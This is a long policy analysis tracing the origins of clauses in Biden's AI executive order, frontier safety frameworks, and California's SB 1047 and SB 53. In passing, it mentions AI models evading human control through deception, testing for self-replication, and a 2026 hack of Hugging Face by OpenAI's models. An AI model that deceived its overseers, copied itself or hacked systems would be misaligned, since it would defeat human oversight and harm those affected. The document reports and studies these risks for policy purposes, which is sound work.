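The order's definition of a dual-use foundation model probably owes more to a different text. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023) listed abilities that might make a model too dangerous to leave unregulated. One was "Evading human control through means of deception and obfuscation." The order has "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". Both lists also include powerful cyberattacks and helping non-experts to make biological or chemical weapons. The order adds radiological and nuclear weapons and leaves out the paper's fourth example, personalised disinformation.

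The phrase about deception is not standard legal language, so someone who worked on the order had probably read the paper, unless both drew on an earlier text. The paper's lead author, Markus Anderljung, worked at GovAI, but three of its first six authors worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. A safety group can claim only part of the credit for this definition.

Until the government had written guidance on red-teaming, the order required companies to report the results of any tests they had run on four subjects: biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. These subjects came from the voluntary commitments that seven AI companies had made at the White House in July 2023, which listed much the same four in the same sequence. The companies had already promised internal and third-party testing (Low, 2023), and the order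 added a duty to report the results. At least one of the subjects, self-replication, may have begun with a safety group, since METR, then called ARC Evals, had tested whether GPT-4 could replicate itself before OpenAI released the model in March 2023.

Section 4.2 also told the Commerce Department to propose rules for American companies that rent out computing power. The rules would require them to report foreign customers who trained large models, and to make their foreign resellers verify customers' identities. Biden built this part on an order that Trump signed on 19 January 2021, the day before leaving office, and borrowed its definitions. RAND and GovAI had both wanted broader checks. Matheny had proposed that federal contracts require cloud companies to screen all customers, foreign or American, before letting them train large models. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer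 Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) made a fuller case for customer checks, but it appeared in October, probably too late to shape the order.

### Who chose 10^26?

In April, Matheny suggested a threshold of 10^27 "bit operations" for training runs. In his 22 June testimony to a House committee, *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Matheny, 2023), he gave the figure as 10^26 operations. He may only have changed the unit. If an operation on a 16-bit number counts as 16 bit operations, then 10^27 bit operations are about 6 × 10^25 ordinary ones, which is close to 10^26.

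Two weeks or so later, Anderljung and colleagues also used 10^26 as an example. They made no firm recommendation, but suggested that a blanket exemption for smaller models would spare academics and small developers. They estimated that a run of that size would cost nearly $100 million or more in computing power alone. In September, Alstott (2023) justified the number to the Senate in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* on the grounds that it was several times the computing power used to make any previous AI system. A threshold there would cover the next generation of models but not existing ones.

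No official has said publicly who put the figure in the order. RAND is the likeliest source, since Matheny used it first and RAND reportedly supplied drafts of section 4. But the July paper was also circulating, and its wording seems to have reached the drafters. Someone in the government could also have chosen 10^26 independently, because it was the first power of ten above the training compute of the largest known models.

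The cluster threshold helps show how closely the government followed RAND. Matheny had proposed 1,000 AI chips, and Alstott later proposed 10,000. Reaching the order's threshold of 10^20 operations per second would have taken roughly 50,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100s, the leading AI chip of 2023, depending on the precision of the arithmetic. So either the officials chose their own number or RAND gave them a different one in private.

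The biological threshold of 10^23 has no known source, and the order doesn't explain why it is a thousand times lower than the main one. Neither Matheny nor Alstott mentioned the lower figure in testimony. Anderljung and colleagues deliberately left narrow biological models out of their definition and suggested more targeted rules for them.

People have since argued about whether 10^26 was a good choice. Anthony Aguirre, the executive director of the Future of Life Institute, said in the ABC News story that computing power was by general consensus the best available measure. The computer scientist Sara Hooker saw "no clear scientific support" for using such thresholds as a proxy for risk. *Frontier AI Regulation* lists Hooker as a contributor but warns that a listing does not imply agreement with every claim in the paper.

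### Did RAND give only technical assistance?

Think tanks often help officials turn their plans into workable text, but an AI researcher quoted by Politico thought RAND had done more. In the passage that Liberty Nation reproduced, the researcher described helping an administration to draft "its own priorities" as "technical assistance" and "serving as the initial recommender for key provisions" as "influence".

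The evidence favours the view that RAND influenced the reporting duty. Matheny publicly proposed the duty's main features six months before Biden signed the order, and RAND's spokesperson reportedly conceded that RAND had made initial recommendations for some provisions. That concession is more credible because RAND was trying to play down its part. The technical assistance account could still be right, since Matheny's testimony might have looked the same if White House officials had asked RAND in early 2023 for a way to monitor frontier models. A dated request from the White House would be good evidence for this, but none is public.

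Cruz went further and claimed that the order captured all six of the recommendations in Alstott's September testimony. The texts do not support him.

| What Alstott proposed | What the order did |
|---|---|
| Owners of large clusters report them, secure them and check the customers who run very large computations | Required the reports, but aimed customer checks only at foreigners |
| Developers of models above 10^26 operations protect them from theft | Made developers describe their protections, but set no minimum |
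| Independent assessors review frontier models, and unsafe ones can be held back | Made developers report their own test results |
| Companies and the government get a safe harbor for sharing safety problems | Created no such safe harbor in section 4 |
| Sellers of synthetic genes and gene-synthesis machines check their customers | Called for customer screening methods as part of a voluntary framework |
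| Sellers screen synthetic genetic material above a set length, such as 50 base pairs | Encouraged screening and tied federal research money to it, but set no length |

The order addresses the subjects of five of the six proposals, but is weaker than the proposal in every case. RAND got the government to collect information, but it did not get the independent reviews or the power to stop a release. Alstott's testimony is also poor evidence of where the clauses came from, because he gave it only six weeks before the signing. RAND may already have been working on the drafts by then, so he could have been describing text he knew was coming.

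The money from Open Philanthropy is weaker evidence than the testimony. Muehlhauser and Matheny wanted similar things, and Muehlhauser recommended large gifts to Matheny's organisation, RAND. You would expect this whether Open Philanthropy paid RAND to promote its ideas or funded Matheny because he already held them. *RAND Corporation Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*, Open Philanthropy's explanation of a later gift of $2.5 million, cites his earlier work in intelligence research and at the White House. Matheny testified in April, so the October gift cannot explain his testimony. Open Philanthropy had also supported RAND that April, but Matheny would hardly have needed the money to form his views.

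### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Some companies make custom DNA, and a customer could try to buy the genes of a dangerous virus. Section 4.4 of the executive order gave the White House science office 180 days to write a framework for screening these purchases. Agencies that fund life-science research then had to make their grantees buy only from suppliers that followed the framework. The order also required officials to develop technical standards for screening and to stress-test the companies' screening systems.

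The idea of screening gene-synthesis orders was much older than the worry about AI. Leading gene-synthesis companies formed a consortium in 2009 to screen orders voluntarily, and the US health department issued guidance in 2010. The Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which both work on biosecurity, had pressed for wider screening for years. Under the executive order, the new framework should incorporate existing government guidance where appropriate.

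AI safety advocates and RAND took up screening late, but they added a new argument for it. Alstott told senators that AI was making biological attacks easier just as synthesis machines were becoming cheaper and more widespread. Anderljung and colleagues also recommended screening, in a passing remark about reducing the harm AI could do. RAND may have helped get the clause into an order about AI. There is no public evidence of who thought of tying screening to research funding, which gave a voluntary system some force.

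### What survived the revocation

When Trump revoked the order in January 2025, the Commerce Department had proposed permanent rules for both developers and cloud companies but had finalised neither set, so no regulation kept the reporting duty in place. Trump could have continued collecting the reports under Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which was still in force, but he chose not to.

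State bills continued to use the 10^26 threshold. The DNA-screening framework, which the science office had published in April 2024, also stayed in place at first, but Trump ordered its revision in May 2025.

RAND is difficult to place on the origin scale. Its work ranges from health care to nuclear strategy, so this report does not define it as a safety group and rates clauses that came from it "begun elsewhere". Someone who looked only at Alstott's team and its work on catastrophic risks might count that team as a safety group. The reporting duty would then move up to "proposed by a safety group and written by others", or to "drafted by a safety group" if RAND's drafts turned out to contain the final wording.

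| Clause | Verdict | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on training runs, weights and clusters | Begun elsewhere | RAND, possibly with ideas from the White House |
| List of dangerous capabilities | Proposed by a safety group and written by others | GovAI, jointly with staff of AI companies |
| Subjects of the red-team tests | Begun elsewhere | The companies' July 2023 commitments |
| Threshold of 10^26 operations | Begun elsewhere | Probably RAND |
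| Threshold of 10^23 for biological models | Undetermined | None documented |
| Threshold for computing clusters | Undetermined | RAND proposed the idea but published different numbers |
| Checks on foreign cloud customers | Begun elsewhere | Trump's order of January 2021 |
| Screening of synthetic DNA | Begun elsewhere | Industry practice, federal guidance and biosecurity groups |

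## Safety frameworks: from an evaluator's proposal to a legal duty

Biden's order only required companies to report their test results. Under a safety framework, a company decides before testing what it will do if the results are bad.

A typical framework starts with a capability threshold, a point at which a model could help cause severe harm. One common threshold is the ability to help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. The company tests its models for that ability during training and before release. It also lists mitigations, the protections that a model past the threshold would need, such as strong security for the weights and filters that block dangerous requests. If a model passes the threshold before the mitigations are ready, the company must hold back the release and sometimes stop training.

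Anthropic (2023) adopted the first published framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels that US laboratories use for dangerous germs. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it passed half of a set of tasks testing whether it could copy itself and survive without human help. Abilities also counted if someone could bring them out after training for less than 1% of the training cost.

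Before training a level 3 model, Anthropic had to secure the weights well enough that criminals and other non-state attackers were unlikely to steal them. It could not release the model if expert testers found a meaningful risk of catastrophic misuse. It promised to pause training or delay release whenever its safety measures fell behind. It left level 4 undefined but promised to write the tests for it before training a level 3 model.

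### The proposal that came out last

METR published its proposal for safety frameworks on 26 September 2023, a week after Anthropic adopted one. Senator Scott Wiener had also announced a bill by then, SB 294, which TIME reported on 13 September and which would have made AI companies practise "responsible scaling". Both Anthropic and Wiener had already been getting advice from METR or its parent organisation, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), so the dates don't show that METR took the idea from them.

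In METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), the group listed five components of a good policy:

- **Limits:** which dangerous capabilities would make it unsafe to continue
- **Protections:** which safeguards the company needs to contain the risk
- **Evaluation:** how the company will catch early warning signs
- **Response:** whether it will pause if its protections fall behind
- **Accountability:** how outsiders can check that it keeps its word, and how it may change the policy

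METR credited much of the content to Paul Christiano, the researcher who founded ARC.

Anthropic wrote in its policy that it was following the spirit of the framework Christiano and METR were developing, and in its announcement it credited METR with "originating and spearheading" that framework. This is good evidence of METR's influence, because companies usually like to take credit for their own safety work. It isn't conclusive, because a company that sets its own safety rules also benefits from showing that it listened to outsiders. Christiano had worked at OpenAI with several of Anthropic's founders, so they may have been exchanging ideas for years. Anthropic also named other influences, including government proposals in the UK, the EU and the United States.

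The evidence on SB 294 comes from a press release by Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*. SB 294 was an intent bill, which California legislators use to gather comments on an idea before they write the full text. Developers of the most advanced models would have had to give the state plans covering the risks they were testing for, how they would improve the tests, what they would do at signs of danger, and when they would consider it dangerous to add new capabilities. This is close to METR's list. Wiener's office wrote that it had consulted ARC, as well as people in industry and academia, but did not specify what ARC had contributed. It also quoted Christiano in favour of requiring such policies by law. Other parts of the bill had other sources, such as its public computing cluster, which built on a proposal from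 Stanford.

METR wrote that it had designed these policies for companies, not for policymakers, which is hard to reconcile with Christiano's endorsement of a bill. METR revised that paragraph a month after publication because some readers worried that people would treat voluntary policies as a substitute for regulation. Elsewhere in the post, METR said it hoped the policies would serve as a testbed for later rules.

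The idea came from a safety group, but safety advocates were divided over it, and not all safety groups campaigned for it. elifland's *Responsible Scaling Policies* (2023), an index page on the forum LessWrong, lists one post that called the policies "pauses done right" and another, by Siméon Campos, that called them "risk management done wrong".

### From one company to sixteen

The British government spread the idea to other companies. In September 2023, while the government was preparing for that November's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, Technology Secretary Michelle Donelan asked leading developers to set out their safety policies in nine areas. Anthropic replied by letter on 5 October, according to its *Our response to the UK Government’s internal AI safety policy enquiries*. Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI published their answers on 27 October.

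On the same day, the UK government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a guide to what good answers might contain. Six of its nine areas came from the commitments that companies had made at the White House in July. "Responsible capability scaling", which the government put first, was not one of those six. The guide kept the core of METR's proposal, which was that companies should set thresholds in advance, tie mitigations to each one and prepare to pause if the mitigations were not in place. But the government defined thresholds by how much risk was acceptable, whereas METR had defined its limits by what a model could do. The government gave fraud as an example alongside cyberattacks. It also wanted companies to tell governments when a model reached a threshold.

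The government thanked ARC, GovAI, the Future of Life Institute, RAND and several others for their contributions, and it showed the guide to the companies before publication. Christiano also sat on the panel that reviewed a separate discussion paper for the summit, which is a little more evidence of ARC's access (UK Government, 2023). None of this shows who wrote the passage on scaling.

The UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* described responsible capability scaling as something several companies were "already putting into action". But before that day, only Anthropic had published a policy of this kind, and its policy was five weeks old.

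OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Like Anthropic, both link thresholds to safeguards, but each company uses its own terms. In the versions that METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares, OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model with "High" capabilities, and during development if the capabilities are "Critical". Google DeepMind identifies the ways a model could cause severe harm, then determines the smallest set of abilities the model would need to do so.

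METR claims to have introduced the concept behind all these policies. Anthropic's acknowledgement supports that claim for its own policy. The evidence is weaker for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which could have taken the idea from METR, from Anthropic or from the British request that both companies had answered.

On 21 May 2024, at a second summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The text (AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024) has the same core as METR's proposal. Each company agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, explain how it would stay below them and, "in the extreme", not develop or deploy a model at all. They had more freedom than METR had wanted, because they could define a threshold by capabilities, estimated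 risk, existing safeguards or the setting in which people would use the model. CSIS thinks the companies probably negotiated the wording with the two host governments in the weeks before the summit.

The reactions in the UK Government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* suggest that companies and safety groups recognised their own ideas in the commitments. OpenAI's Anna Makanju compared the commitments to the Preparedness Framework. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, welcomed them as the "red lines" her organisation thought vital. Dan Hendrycks, who ran the Center for AI Safety but spoke as an adviser to Elon Musk's xAI, said they would help lay the foundation for domestic regulation.

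### Did lawmakers copy the companies?

A year later, supporters of SB 53 presented its framework duty as a modest step. Senator Scott Wiener's office wrote that several California developers had designed "industry-leading safety practices" and that the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments". Anthropic described the bill similarly in its letter supporting it. If they were right, the duty came from industry and legislators only made it compulsory. In the rival account, a safety group invented the duty, and it reached the law through the companies that adopted it.

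Calling the bill a codification made it look undemanding to Newsom and reflected well on Anthropic. In his office's *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, Wiener had also pitched its predecessor, SB 1047, as a "light touch" measure, even though that bill went well beyond what companies were doing.

The dates count against the idea that the duty came from codifying company practice. When Wiener announced SB 294, no company had published a framework, so there was no established practice to codify, although Anthropic must have been close to finishing its policy and Wiener's office may have known that. About a dozen companies had frameworks by the time SB 53 passed, but only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the Seoul summit. The others followed after governments had asked for frameworks much like the ones METR had proposed.

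Codification is more convincing as an explanation of why the duty passed. CSIS found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while modest ones that matched industry practice had become law. A company that already has a framework has less reason to fight a law requiring one, and may want its competitors to face the same costs.

Better evidence could change this account. Drafts or emails from the summer of 2023 might show whether ARC supplied the four items in SB 294 or only commented on them. Internal company documents might show that OpenAI or Google DeepMind had planned thresholds and pauses before METR began advising companies, which would mean the idea had more than one origin. That is possible, since staff of both companies co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper that recommended risk assessments before release.

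METR wanted companies to stop when their protections fell behind, and most of the company frameworks contain some promise of that kind. SB 53 contains no general duty to stop, and staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that it sets no particular standards for what companies disclose. The lack of a general duty to stop does not show whether legislators started from METR's proposal or from company policies, because they would have had to leave the promise out in either case.

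The core of the duty is a written policy that ties safeguards to capability thresholds. On present evidence, this core counts as "proposed by a safety group and written by others". What would have happened without METR is less certain. Companies had already promised at the White House to do safety testing, so some duty to publish a safety policy might well have followed anyway, though perhaps without the thresholds.

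### How much of the duty was new

In July 2025, *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared company practice with the third draft of the EU code. The researchers searched the public documents of more than a dozen companies for passages relevant to each measure in the draft's safety and security section. For most measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies. Campos, the critic of responsible scaling policies, was a co-author, so the team had no obvious bias toward the industry.

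This supports the view that most of the code had some precedent, but it doesn't show that most companies already complied. Five companies out of more than a dozen is a minority, and a relevant passage may promise much less than the measure requires. For example, a company that mentions outside testing has not necessarily agreed to let independent testers examine every major model. The researchers said they were not assessing legal compliance, and they relied on what companies had published, which may differ from what the companies did.

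METR's December 2025 comparison of twelve company policies is more detailed. The right-hand column below matches each element to METR's original proposal.

| Element | Policies that contain it (of 12) | Component of the 2023 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Limits |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Protections |
| Mitigations for deployment | 12 | Protections |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Response |
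| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Response |
| Tests that bring out a model's full abilities | 7 | Evaluation |
| Set times for testing | 9 | Evaluation |
| Internal or external oversight | 12 | Accountability |
| Rules for updating the policy | 12 | Accountability |

METR chose the nine elements itself, so their match with its own proposal is weak evidence of influence. The number of companies that included each element is more useful. Every company promised some mitigations and oversight, but a quarter had no capability thresholds, which are central to the idea, and a third had no conditions for halting development.

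By early 2025, four more companies had joined the original 16 Seoul signatories. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six of the twenty, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, as having published no framework. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. A legal duty to write a framework for severe risks would be new for companies like these.

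The duty also affects companies that already had frameworks, because they could rewrite a voluntary one whenever they liked. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, five of them from 2026. By the April version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company had moved its notes on the safety levels to an appendix and devoted much of the main text to risk reports and a safety roadmap. Under SB 53, a large developer can still rewrite its framework, but it must publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

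## California's SB 1047: the vetoed bill that supplied text for later laws

Parts of SB 53, including its public computing cluster, first appeared in SB 1047. Senator Scott Wiener introduced that bill on 7 February 2024, and LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024) lists ten amended versions between March and August. The Senate first passed the bill by 32 votes to 1, but the final Senate vote, after months of changes meant to satisfy critics, was 29 to 9. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

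### What the final text required

The version that legislators sent to Newsom, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing power. It was meant to prevent "critical harms", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also included cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and crimes that a model committed with little human oversight, if they caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

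Before training such a model, a developer had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe the tests for critical harm and the conditions for a shutdown, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. The developer also had to publish a redacted copy. The shutdown duty covered only copies the developer controlled, so it did not apply to copies of open models that others had downloaded.

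Under the bill, a developer had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm before releasing it, and could not release it if the risk was unreasonable. From 2026, an independent auditor would check the developer's compliance every year. Developers had 72 hours to report safety incidents to the Attorney General, and could not punish employees or contractors who took concerns to the state. Companies renting out large computing clusters had to identify any customer who used enough computing power to train a covered model, and be able to cut that customer off.

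The maximum penalty was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30% for later ones. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximums were $10 million and $30 million. These penalties applied only if a violation had caused harm or created an imminent threat to public safety, but the Attorney General could seek a court order against any violation.

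The bill would also have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve state regulations on audits and on which models the law covered. A consortium would have planned CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster, if the state budget provided the money.

### What Wiener had before the sponsors joined

Wiener's September 2023 intent bill, SB 294, already contained several of these ideas. Besides the safety plans, his office listed audits by a reviewing body, liability for developers who failed to take precautions, identity checks on cloud customers, and CalCompute.

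Nathan Calvin, then senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, told the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours in an August 2024 interview that Wiener published the intent bill and then looked for organisations to help turn it into detailed legislation. Calvin said Wiener's office approached his group, along with Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, and the three worked on putting "additional technical meat on the bones".

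The documents from 2023 fit Calvin's account, although he had a reason to play up Wiener's role, since a bill looks better coming from a senator than from an advocacy group. Wiener called SB 294 a framework that he would "fill in over the next several months", and the press release mentions none of the three future sponsors. Wiener had consulted the Alignment Research Center by then, but it was not one of the three. Calvin also said Wiener became interested in the subject by talking to people in San Francisco who worried about these risks.

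The sponsors' additions are harder to identify. Akin's *California Senate Bill 294* notes that SB 294 did not define a frontier model. SB 1047 did, using the threshold from Biden's executive order, which was issued between the two bills. Calvin said the bill was meant to "pick up where the Biden executive order left off" and that it covered the same three kinds of risk: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and models that escape human control.

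The shutdown duty, the 72-hour deadline and the penalty formula are not in the SB 294 press release either, but all three were in SB 1047 by March 2024. The sponsors or Wiener's staff may well have drafted them, and Calvin described Wiener himself as "very deeply in the details". Without the working drafts, the origin of all three is undetermined.

### CalCompute and the pricing rules

Astral Codex Ten, a blog popular with people who worry about AI risk, published an account of the bill sourced from anonymous supporters. It credits Economic Security with the idea of CalCompute and says someone apparently made a deal to combine that group's wish list with the safety advocates'.

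SB 294 contradicts the first claim, because it already included CalCompute, based on Stanford's proposal for a National Research Cloud. Economic Security might have privately suggested the idea to Wiener before that bill, but Calvin says the group joined later. The verdict for CalCompute is therefore "begun elsewhere", with Stanford as the source.

CalCompute appealed to some who opposed the rest of the bill. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for an April hearing, presented it as a response to the resource gap between universities and companies. It quoted a report that Meta wanted 350,000 specialised AI chips while Stanford's language-processing group had 68. The Chamber of Progress, which opposed the bill, praised CalCompute. The Future of Life Institute also liked it, but warned that private donations could give AI companies influence over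 the project and asked for limits on donors. The final text let the University of California accept private donations and did not include those limits.

Economic Security has a stronger claim to the bill's pricing rules, which it probably proposed but which are not in the final text. Early versions of SB 1047 required cloud companies and frontier developers to publish uniform prices and banned unlawful discrimination between customers. There is nothing about pricing in the SB 294 press release. In the April analysis, Economic Security defended the rules by arguing that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to both computing power and large models. The Center for AI Safety and Encode Justice wrote instead about dangerous capabilities, testing and security, though staff chose the excerpts and the full letters may have overlapped more.

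### Clauses that grew in committee

Under the March 2024 text, developers would conduct audits "as appropriate", and a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would accredit outside experts to certify compliance. The Future of Life Institute asked Wiener to go further, either by letting the Division audit companies itself or by requiring independent audits by third parties that the Division had certified. The Senate staff quoted this request and added that relying on independent audits "may be critical".

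In June 2024, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* proposed amendments that closely matched the institute's second option. From 2028, a developer would need a certificate from an accredited auditor before releasing a model. The institute's request had been on the record for two months, and another committee had endorsed the idea while citing it. The compulsory audit therefore counts as "proposed by a safety group and written by others", although the Assembly staff might have reached the idea on their own, since the bill already provided for accreditation. Later, while most changes were weakening the bill, the start date was moved up to 2026. It is not clear who asked for that.

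The institute did not get everything it asked for. The $500 million damage threshold stayed, even though the institute argued that developers could hardly estimate such a figure in early tests.

The same Assembly committee's June amendments created the Board of Frontier Models, a five-member body with seats for industry, academia and the open-source community, and placed the Division under it. The committee opened its analysis with a letter from current and former employees of AI companies, who warned that their employers had strong financial incentives to avoid oversight. Wiener promised further work on the whistleblower clause, and the final text gave employees an anonymous way to complain inside the company. The letter may have prompted that addition, though the clause's basic ban on retaliation resembles existing labour law.

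### What Anthropic asked for and what it got

On 23 July 2024, Anthropic (2024) sent the Assembly Appropriations Committee a seven-page letter offering to support SB 1047 if the legislature made many changes. The company argued that AI safety was too young a field for the state to prescribe methods and punish companies before any harm had occurred. It wanted developers to write their own protocols and face liability if a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe. The committee passed an amended bill in mid-August, so the requests can be compared with the final text.

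| Anthropic's request | Final text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Make the quality of a protocol a factor in judging "reasonable care" | Lists it first among four factors | Met |
| Delete the pricing rules | Contains no pricing rules | Met |
| Remove references to perjury | Requires an ordinary signed statement of compliance | Met |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Abolishes it, but moves some of its powers to another agency and keeps the Board | Mostly met |
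| Count a fine-tuned model as new only above $10 million or 10% of the original cost, whichever is greater | Uses $10 million, plus a compute threshold | Partly met |
| Sharply limit enforcement before harm occurs | Limits penalties, but allows court orders against any violation | Partly met |
| Delete customer checks by cloud companies | Keeps them | Refused |
| Exclude contractors from the whistleblower rules | Includes them | Refused |
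| Allow 15 days to report incidents | Allows 72 hours | Refused |
| Delete the catch-all category of critical harm | Keeps it | Refused |

The first row is the best evidence of Anthropic's influence, because the request was specific and the final bill's wording is close to it. Anthropic had asked that "the quality of the company's SSP" (its safety and security protocol) help determine whether a developer had used reasonable care. The final bill lists "the quality of a developer's safety and security protocol" for the same purpose. The June version required protocols to give "reasonable assurance" against critical harm, a standard Anthropic criticised, and the final version required "reasonable care" instead. Anthropic had also asked the legislature to delete section 22605, which contained the pricing rules, and the final bill's section numbers jump from 22604 to 22606.

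Both sides of the negotiation gave similar accounts. In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) described the new bill as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". Anthropic would probably have claimed more than half if it had been trying to exaggerate its influence. Calvin said the legislature had made "a good fraction" of the requested changes, though some in a different form.

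Anthropic may not have been the only cause of each change. Calvin said California's large budget deficit gave the Appropriations Committee its own reason to avoid paying for a new regulator. Trade associations had been attacking the bill for months and would have welcomed most of the cuts. The Division might have been dropped even without Anthropic's letter, but the clause on protocol quality probably would not have been added, so it counts as "begun elsewhere", with Anthropic as the source.

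Anthropic told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It was more critical of SB 1047 a year later, when it endorsed SB 53 and contrasted it with the earlier bill's "prescriptive technical mandates". By then SB 53 included two changes that Anthropic had requested for SB 1047 and been refused. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, SB 53 allowed 15 days for most incident reports and no longer protected whistleblowers who were contractors. This suggests that Anthropic's letter still had influence, but other companies could have asked for the same changes in 2025.

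### The veto

In his veto message, Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models. In a passage quoted by Astral Codex Ten, he wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. He also worried that the bill could curtail innovation.

Newsom's stated reason had a close precedent in industry lobbying, whether or not he got it from there. In April, a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce told the Senate committee that smaller models "can present much greater risks" than larger ones, and that the bill's definition was therefore both too broad and too narrow. The blog's author doubted that anyone really held Newsom's view, since the bill's opponents had mostly wanted less regulation of small models.

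The blog's explanation was that Newsom owed favours to wealthy opponents of the bill, such as the investor Ron Conway, who had donated to him. The accusation comes from the losing side, and the evidence for it is circumstantial. Newsom also faced pressure from his own party. Nancy Pelosi opposed the bill, and eight of California's members of Congress wrote to him that the concerns behind it were "hypothetical", according to Mission Local.

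Newsom announced the expert Working Group on the day of the veto. Senator Scott Wiener later recounted that Newsom asked it to help develop "workable guardrails". The group's advice shaped the next bill, and one of its leaders, Fei-Fei Li, had written publicly against SB 1047. Calvin said her piece wrongly claimed that the shutdown duty applied to open models.

### What the later laws kept

SB 53 and the RAISE Act kept SB 1047's disclosure requirements for companies and dropped most of its limits on what they could do. SB 53 also kept CalCompute almost unchanged, again describing a cluster for AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable" and again making the plan depend on funding.

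California's SB 53 kept SB 1047's incident reporting requirement but narrowed the definition of an incident. Under SB 1047, a model that acted without a user's request could trigger a report if this demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. Under SB 53, most reportable incidents involve actual injury or other harm. SB 1047's broader definition gives some support to Wiener's claim, in Mission Local, that the bill would have covered the 2026 hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. OpenAI could still have argued that the hack did not increase the risk of anything as severe as mass casualties or $500 million in damage.

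The RAISE Act column below refers to the text as New York rewrote it in 2026.

| Clause in SB 1047 | Origin | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and security protocol | Proposed by a safety group and written by others | Kept as a "frontier AI framework" | Kept, in SB 53's form |
| Shutdown capability | Undetermined | Dropped | Dropped |
| Ban on releasing models with unreasonable risks | Undetermined | Dropped | Dropped |
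| Compulsory third-party audits | Proposed by a safety group and written by others | Dropped | Dropped |
| Incident reports within 72 hours | Undetermined | Kept, usually with 15 days | Kept, with 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Begun elsewhere: existing labour law | Kept for fewer people | Dropped |
| Customer checks by cloud companies | Undetermined | Dropped | Dropped |
| Board of Frontier Models | Begun elsewhere: an Assembly committee | Dropped | Dropped, but New York created its own oversight office |
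| Penalties tied to training cost | Undetermined | Replaced by a $1 million maximum | Replaced by fixed maximums |
| CalCompute | Begun elsewhere: Stanford | Kept | Dropped |

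## California's SB 53: where its clauses came from

SB 53 started out much smaller than the law Newsom signed. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025) reports that the bill Wiener introduced in February was largely about protecting whistleblowers at AI companies. Some safety advocates were disappointed that he had left out SB 1047's reporting and auditing rules. The 27 March version contained only whistleblower protections and CalCompute. Nobody had registered opposition when the Senate Judiciary Committee considered it in April, and the Senate later passed it 37 to 0.

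Wiener then expanded the bill twice in about a week. On 8 July he added duties to publish a safety protocol (later called the "framework"), issue transparency reports and report serious incidents. For a hearing on 16 July he accepted further amendments from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, including capability thresholds, 24-hour notice of imminent danger and third-party audits.

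The timing has two likely explanations. Newsom's Working Group had published its final report on 17 June, which gave Wiener recommendations the governor had asked for. Then, at the start of July, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium that would largely have blocked state AI laws. Encode AI described itself as "instrumental" in rallying opposition to the moratorium, and said it had led five open letters representing more than 150 organisations. Encode had an interest in claiming credit, but if its account is right, a safety group helped keep SB 53 possible in a way that comparing texts would not show.

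### What the Working Group recommended

The Working Group report, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues' *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), did not endorse or oppose any bill. Its approach was "trust but verify". Companies know the most about their own models, so the state should make them disclose more and help outsiders to check what they disclose. The main recommendations were:

- **Transparency:** Companies should publish more about where they get their data, their safety practices, their security, their testing before release and the effects of their models afterwards.
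- **Outside testing:** Independent researchers need legal protection, because companies' terms of service often forbid them to look for dangerous flaws.
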